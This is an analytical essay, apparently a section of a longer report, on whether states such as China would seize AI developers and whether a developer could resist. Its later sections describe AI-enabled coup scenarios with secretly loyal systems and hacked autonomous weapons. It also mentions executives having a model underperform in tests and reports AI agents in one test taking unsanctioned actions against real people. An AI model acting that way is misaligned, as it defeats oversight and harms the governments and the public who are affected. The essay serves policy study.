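The best statistical evidence on when states seize valuable businesses comes from the oil industry. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In the paper's model of a government dealing repeatedly with a foreign-owned oil company, nationalisation is inefficient but still happens when prices are high. The intuition is that a high oil price increases the immediate gain from seizing the field, while much of the cost comes later.

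According to a summary on VoxEU, the authors got the same result whether they measured institutions by the limits on the leader's power or by the level of democracy. The result also held when they compared each country only with itself at other times, which matters because countries that often nationalise may differ from others in many ways unrelated to their institutions.

The study is evidence against relying too much on cost as a deterrent, because governments took oil companies even though it was wasteful. The AI equivalent of a jump in the oil price would be a model suddenly becoming much more valuable to the army or the economy, and China's leaders face few of the institutional limits that the study measured. But a seized model falls behind within months, while an oil field keeps producing for decades. Seizure is therefore worth less to a government that cannot keep the research going,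 and a government that wants a model has a reason to seize it as soon as it is ready.

### The campaign against China's internet platforms

Between 2020 and 2022, Beijing punished some of its most successful private companies without seizing them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic revenue, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. That July, days after the taxi company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan a year later.

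The fines were small compared with what shareholders lost. Alibaba's share price in New York fell by about 80% between late October 2020 and late October 2022, while the Nasdaq index, which includes most large American technology companies, fell only slightly. The campaign cannot explain the whole difference, because China also had strict pandemic lockdowns and a collapsing property market, and US regulators were threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. A better measure would compare similar Chinese companies that the campaign did and did not affect, but few large private companies could have felt safe from it.

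Beijing eased the pressure from late 2022 and began to praise platform companies again, which suggests that officials thought the pressure had become too expensive. A 2025 law on promoting the private economy reaffirmed the importance of private firms. Investors suffered a severe loss, but Alibaba kept its engineers and its ability to build new technology, and it went on to develop some of the world's most popular open-weight models.

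Alibaba's recovery can support either side of the argument about seizure. An official might conclude that Chinese companies can be punished heavily and still innovate. But Alibaba's managers stayed in charge throughout and could expect to keep future profits, and a seizure would remove both reasons to rebuild.

### The Dutch takeover of Nexperia

The Dutch state's takeover of Nexperia in 2025 showed how such a move can damage a company whose operations are spread across countries. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and factories in Hamburg and Manchester that make wafers of chips, which plants in Asia cut up, package and test. The largest of these plants, in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, handled about 70% of Nexperia's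 shipments before the dispute, the company's Chinese head said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

At the end of September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia. According to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026), he feared that Europe would lose critical knowledge and production facilities. The order barred Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. In October the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam, suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

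These measures gave the Dutch side legal control of the company, but not of the plant in Dongguan. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, forcing Honda and other carmakers to halt production of some models (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). China lifted the ban after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping at the end of October. The Dutch government suspended its order in November as a "show of goodwill".

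The company stayed divided because the court's measures remained in force and neither half would cooperate. The Chinese arm said headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, while headquarters said the Chinese arm was ignoring its instructions. A year later, headquarters still could not get basic accounts from its subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

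Nexperia's Chinese arm has since found Chinese wafer suppliers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports an executive's claim that the Chinese arm reached mass production on a new type of wafer in under 11 months. Yicai Global describes only "risk production" in July and August, meaning early runs before the process is fully proven. Nexperia's headquarters is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

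Each side has also gone to its own courts. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and in August the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing the business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The administrators are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech claims the administrators proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outsiders, which it calls expropriation. The administrators deny that they are currently trying to split the company.

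Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue fell by only about 1%, to $2.04 billion, but the first three quarters of that year came before the split, so the figure is a poor measure of the lasting damage. Wingtech has fared worse, with a loss of 623 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, against a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Its shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year.

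The Dutch government bore very little of this harm. It fell mainly on the two companies, their shareholders and carmakers as far away as Japan. Suspending the order did not reunite the company. Dutch officials may still think the outcome was worth it, because the European factories and their know-how stayed in Europe.

If the Chinese government seized a Chinese developer, it would be in a stronger position than the Dutch government was with Nexperia, because most of the staff and many of the machines would be within reach of its police. The Nexperia case is a closer parallel for a developer's foreign business. If Chinese officials took over ByteDance, its managers in Singapore would have to choose between instructions from Beijing and Singaporean law. A split between the company's Chinese and foreign operations would be less damaging than Nexperia's in one respect, because both halves could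 keep the software, as in the Yandex case, whereas a chip factory cannot send the same wafers to both.

### Why Beijing prefers to steer

The Cairo Review essay argues that Americans who think Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight are partly right but mostly misled. Chinese officials have so many ways to direct a private company that they rarely need to own it. For example, they can send government contracts to cooperative firms and draw developers into projects with state-owned companies. The essay calls this a "strategic exoskeleton" built around the AI industry. The official planning documents it cites support that reading. They mention the government buying and leasing computing services, evaluating models and monitoring their risks, all of which it could do without owning the developers.

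The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A company or model becomes strategically indispensable while the company resists guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing.
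- American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Beijing loses control over computing because developers rely on foreign clusters, clouds or capital.

Even then, the essay predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, limits on foreign use and direct instructions. They would formally nationalise a company only if these measures failed, or if the company had become both central and unmanageable.

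Events since June are a small test of the essay's prediction. Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres comes close to the fifth condition, and America's November rule threatened Chinese access to computing, as in the third. The government proposed export controls on model weights and required companies to register transfers, but there is no public sign that it has seized a developer. This fits the prediction, though half a year is a short time and seizures would be rare under almost any theory.

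The essay is more persuasive about the order in which Beijing would act than about how long it would wait. Officials can always say they have one more instrument to try, so an outsider cannot know in advance when they will decide that steering has failed. The essay also warns that the exoskeleton could become heavy enough to stifle the companies inside, which would then gradually lose researchers and foreign customers for much the same reasons as after a raid.

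According to the essay, the United States would probably also prefer indirect control, but for different reasons. A direct takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and constitutional rights, and the government would have to sort out the developer's contracts with cloud companies, chip suppliers and business customers. In the essay's view, Washington is more likely to treat developers like arms manufacturers, which remain private but depend heavily on the government and must put its needs first in a crisis.

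### A quiet takeover, and an emergency

The cost argument is weaker against a takeover that few people notice. Officials could leave the founder and engineers in place, keep the service running, and insist on approving the decisions that matter to them. Customers would see no interruption, and foreign investors might suspect a takeover, but suspicion would frighten them less than a raid.

China already has some ways to influence AI companies without seizing them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of firms such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek. It found that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and special shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. In mid-2026 the national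 AI fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek. Angela Zhang sees the investment as a way to align DeepSeek's products with the rest of China's AI industry, including its domestic chips.

Cheng and Lim regard these arrangements as more collaborative than autocratic. Their evidence on what the documents allow is good, but they acknowledge that public sources do not capture every channel of influence. A board seat with modest powers under the company's constitution may carry much more influence when the Party has chosen its holder. Still, a board seat leaves the weights and the keys with the company's own staff, so the state can influence the system but cannot run it alone.

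A quiet takeover works best when the company's managers would probably have cooperated without one. If the founder is determined to resist, officials have to replace him or watch him closely, and his colleagues will notice. A state that becomes a shareholder also loses money if it later disrupts the company. Zhang thinks that public stakes in AI developers, which have been proposed in the US, could make Washington hesitate to intervene for this reason.

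The losses from a seizure would deter a government least in an emergency. In a war over Taiwan, China might already have lost its foreign customers and its access to new Nvidia chips, so a seizure could add little to those losses. Leaders who needed a system that week would also care less about how good the company's models would be in three years. They could not build a discreet relationship with the company in a week, but an existing one would be very useful, because a director appointed years before would already know which engineers to call.

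## Whether a developer could resist or forestall a seizure

A developer may have an AI system more capable than anything the state can use, which could upset the balance of force on which Thompson and Smith base their argument. The developer could turn the system against the government, act before officials realise what it has built, or threaten to destroy the system. No developer is publicly known to have tried any of these. The evidence consists of measurements of what current models can do and reasoning about incentives.

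### The threat to delete the weights

A developer could threaten to delete the weights if police come to seize them. Officials who wanted to use the model would then risk getting only the chips. The threat would not deter a state that only wants to stop the system, because deletion would do that too.

Suppose a working model is worth *V* to the state and seizing it would cost *C*. The state already gets benefits worth *A* from the developer's voluntary cooperation, which a seizure would end. Let *d* be the chance, as officials see it, that the developer would destroy every copy they could reach. A seizure is then worth (1 − *d*)*V* − *C* on average, and officials do better to leave the company alone if

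*d* > 1 − (*A* + *C*) / *V*

If *V* is 100, *A* is 40 and *C* is 20, the threat works when officials put *d* above 40%. If the developer refuses all cooperation, so that *A* is zero, officials would have to put *d* above 80%. The threat is therefore most useful to a company that already gives the government much of what it wants.

A developer that threatened to delete its weights if the state seized them would have difficulty getting officials to believe it. Once the police were inside, deletion would not get the company back, and the managers responsible would probably go to prison. If they handed the weights over instead, they might receive compensation and keep their jobs. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in nuclear deterrence, where carrying out a threat can also be ruinous for the side that made it. One of his answers was for that side to give up its freedom to back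 down. A developer could do this by leaving the decision to people abroad or by making deletion automatic, but it would then risk losing its main asset through a mistake. Investors who had paid billions for the training would be unlikely to agree. Officials might more readily believe a founder who sincerely preferred having no model to letting the army have it, but the founder would still need engineers willing to share the risk.

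The developer must also be able to carry out a threat to delete the weights. A cloud partner that held a copy and had other business to protect could refuse to delete it. A company with a single closely guarded copy would not have this problem, but would be more exposed to a surprise raid.

A developer's threat to destroy its model weights loses most of its force if the state already has a copy. An intelligence agency could have secretly obtained one from an engineer months earlier, and the developer would not know that its threat was weak. If the copy were three months old, destroying the weights would cost the state only three months of progress, which would be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

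Open-weight models also limit what a state loses if a closed model is deleted. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put them four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber operations. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A state that lost a closed model might therefore be able to download something similar within about half a year. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the larger jumps that the best closed models made in April 2026. A developer's threat to delete its model would be most effective if that developer were far ahead of everyone else.

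### Forethought's argument about AI-enabled coups

A company that was far enough ahead in AI might try to fight a seizure. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the most detailed account of how it could do so. Its starting point is that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, which makes it hard for a small group to take over a country. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the systems might no longer need those people.

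Forethought describes AI systems that openly obey one leader and others that are secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built them. Both dangers depend on governments and armies already using the systems. Even without such deployment, a developer with exclusive access to a very powerful system could better resist a seizure.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI could develop gradually. Rising training costs would drive out smaller competitors. Once AI could do AI research, the leading company would improve its models faster than its rivals. Its managers would restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities and then replace the researchers who would otherwise have seen them. A few executives could end up directing millions of copies of a system that is better than human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

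Forethought suggests that an AI company's executives could use its AI to hack into an army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and commanding others. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the weapons, since the weapons might share flaws. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the executives would not have to defeat the whole army. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company, and the chief executive orders his robot workforce to build small drones, which he uses to overpower the country's leaders. A company facing seizure could have the same motive to resist.

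The argument is coherent, but it assumes a lot. The drone scenario requires factories full of general-purpose robots. Forethought says that all the risks it describes require AI much more advanced than existed in April 2025, and that the military systems of the time were not autonomous or widespread enough for hackers to stage a coup with them. The argument also assumes exclusive access, but in the current market the leading model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks. A government facing one rebellious developer could ask the others for help. Forethought thinks the risk would be smaller but still serious if there were several comparable companies. That seems right if their executives acted together or if officials hesitated, but a company that resisted alone would face opponents with nearly the same tools.

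A company resisting a seizure has an easier aim than a coup plotter, since it only has to make officials give up. But the plotters Forethought describes benefit from surprise, which a developer usually lacks because it has already attracted the government's attention by the time it expects a raid.

### Measured cyber capability

Hacking is the part of Forethought's argument that evaluators can test now. AISI estimates how long human experts need for various cyber tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. The measurement is becoming less precise as models improve, because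 only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its later post on the pace of progress, and a joint test with its American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

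| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not reported | 6 of 10 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

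The simulated network is much easier to attack than a government's. The testers give the model access at the start, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and that it would build tests with active defenders. As of 26 October, no post title on AISI's blog mentioned results from such tests.

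The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common browser. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. Avoiding detection would matter a great deal to a company trying to attack a state that was already watching it.

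Chinese developers seem to have weaker cyber capabilities with which to resist a seizure. In the joint test, Kimi K3 made 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component and never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models averaged 20 out of 41. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months, and named cybersecurity as one of their weaker areas. The Chinese state also has experienced hackers, who could use the same models or better-equipped ones.

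These results make it very unlikely that a developer could defeat a major government with today's models, but they are weak evidence about 2028. If the length of the tasks that models can manage kept growing sixfold a year, it would rise from one hour to about 36 hours in two years. Defenders would also have better models by then.

### Fighting from hardware the state can reach

A state can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory, so a company that wanted to use an AI system against the state would have to attack before the raid or from somewhere else. Since Kimi K3 can run on eight chips, a copy on rented machines abroad could continue an attack after the main site lost power. But the millions of copies in Forethought's argument would need very large data centres, which are the easiest for officials to find.

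An attack could delay a raid by disrupting a grid company's computers or the police's communications. It would be less useful against a technician who can open a switch by hand, or against soldiers already at the gate. It would also hurt people who rely on the same grid. In the cost test given earlier, an attack would raise the chance that the firm turns on the state to nearly 100%, and almost any government would then think a seizure worth the disruption.

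The company would also need to be able to stop the attack, because officials have no reason to make concessions if it will continue anyway. Current models do not always stay within their instructions. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A company that used such a system to pressure its government might be unable to stop the attack.

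For now, a developer would also need human help to resist a seizure. Forethought treats people's reluctance to obey illegal orders as an important safeguard against rulers. That reluctance also protects governments from chief executives. Engineers who would refuse to build a surveillance system for the state may be just as unwilling to attack a power grid for their employer.

### Acting before officials understand

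A developer knows about a new model's abilities before the government does. In 2025, Forethought pointed out that companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and that nothing then required them to disclose what those models could do. If AI research sped up, a few months could amount to a very large lead. Executives could also conceal a model's abilities by having it do badly in tests.

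AISI's results give some idea of how quickly outside knowledge of a model goes out of date. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had received a later version of the same model that finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no new product launch had alerted anyone to the change. Results also depend on how much computing power a test uses. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still rising at that limit, so a developer with more computing power might discover abilities that the government's testers had missed, or might not know the full extent of the model's abilities itself.

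In their 2024 study of emergency preparedness, Wasil and colleagues imagine an American developer whose new system makes AI research ten times faster. Some employees are worried but do not know which officials to contact. National security officials have heard that AI progress might suddenly accelerate, but they give other threats higher priority. Wasil and colleagues use this scenario to argue for regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations.

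China's security services could demand answers from any engineer in the country, so a company there would have a harder time keeping secrets. But officials have to know what to ask, and they might not understand an engineer's honest answer.

A company with a few months' warning could send staff and copies of the weights abroad, or publish the weights. Publication would prevent the state from having exclusive control of the model, but it would also give the model to the government, foreign rivals and criminals. A developer that wanted to limit the model's military use would therefore defeat its own purpose by publishing.

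Keeping a capability secret could help a company escape or attack by surprise, but it does not help the company bargain. A capability cannot deter officials who do not know about it, and revealing it gives them a much stronger reason to seize the model. The company might also have to demonstrate the capability to convince them, which would give them time to prepare.

### Taking custody early

A government worried about this can take control of the computing and the research before any company has a decisive system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how China might do so. The scenario is fiction informed by forecasts and war games, and is presented as one of many possible futures.

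In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company. The state creates a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a huge data centre, offices and homes for the researchers. The group soon has almost half of China's AI computing, and the state sends more than 80% of new chips to the zone.

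Under such an arrangement, state employees could hold their own copies and keys, so a developer would gain little by threatening to delete the weights. They could also disconnect the network from inside the site, and would see test results at the same time as the researchers. In the scenario, though, China gathers the chips mainly to catch up with the United States, and gains control over the companies as a result.

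The scenario also shows how a state can gain custody without a raid. Suppose the state's site starts with 10% of the country's chips, the total doubles every year, and 80% of new chips go to the site. The site would have 45% of the total after one year and about 63% after two, without anyone losing a chip. The researchers are harder to move. If a merger takes a year, a company with something to hide has that year to act, and about half of the computing is still elsewhere.

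Custody also creates a new danger. In a hypothetical example from Forethought, the US government puts one man in charge of all frontier AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, has those systems build secret loyalty to him into the army's weapons, and overthrows the President. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. A party leadership that distrusts private founders would have to consider whether it trusted the head of the guarded zone any more than it trusted them.

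A government could also take custody of models in less disruptive ways. It could require developers to deposit each new model in a secure state facility, and it could station inspectors at their offices. The deposits would greatly weaken a developer's threat to delete its models, and the inspectors would make the government less likely to be caught by surprise. The companies could keep their staff, customers and data centres. Beijing has not publicly disclosed such an arrangement with any developer.

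### How closely Chinese policy resembles the scenario

No site like the one in *AI 2027* was publicly known by late 2026. The most physically similar is a cluster in the eastern Chinese city of Wuhu, where 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centres at a total cost of $37 billion. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes it as part of Beijing's effort to organise the country's fragmented data centres. Having the companies' data centres close together would make a raid simpler, but the companies have not merged their research.

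Some other Chinese policies resemble parts of the scenario, but none of these gives the state custody of a private developer's weights. China has built a national computing network and very large data centres, according to *China’s AI takes off* (2026), a briefing published by the National University of Singapore. Zhao, Fan and Han's *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* reports that the state-owned utility Datang opened a 500-megawatt solar plant in a cloud-computing hub in Zhongwei, in the north-west, and that investors took it to be a project for supplying data centres directly. In 2021, a state laboratory, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan began a joint AI project, according to CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development*. A new state company, China National Data Group, has the task of pooling and selling data, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to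 fuel AI and digital economy*.

Researchers describe a much less centralised industry. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls it "managed pluralism", and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, emphasises how brutally Chinese developers compete. Their computing power is also scattered. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips for another fifth. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to have large stockpiles of chips.

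American policy may do more than Beijing's to concentrate this computing. Developers that lose their foreign data centres will need Chinese chips, which are scarce and located where the state can control them. The Straits Times reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect this shift. The large companies have priority for the best Chinese chips, so at first computing might become more concentrated in a few private firms. But if the shortage lasted, the government could decide who got chips and attach conditions, which smaller developers such as Moonshot would have little choice but to accept.

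### Conditions that would have to coincide

To keep operating against the state's will, a developer would need all of the following at once:

- Its system is far better than anything the state can get from rival developers, open-weight models or its own agencies.
- The state has no recent copy of the weights.
- Enough of the system runs on hardware that the state and its allies cannot switch off.
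- The company's staff, or AI systems it can reliably control, are willing to carry out its threats and able to stop when told.
- The company can prepare before officials intervene, and then convince them that its threats are real.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 30% chance of holding, all five would hold about once in 400 cases. But the conditions are not independent. A sudden leap in AI capability would make several of them more likely at once, because it could leave rivals behind, make old copies much less useful and reduce the need for human staff.

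Other conditions conflict with each other. Keeping copies of a system abroad helps it survive a power cut, but it also gives other governments a chance to seize the system and makes a promise to delete every copy harder to believe. The largest data centres provide the most computing power for an attack but are the hardest to hide. A company can avoid some of these conflicts if it only wants to prevent a state from gaining exclusive control, since one surviving copy is enough for that. That copy would not stop police from entering the data centre.
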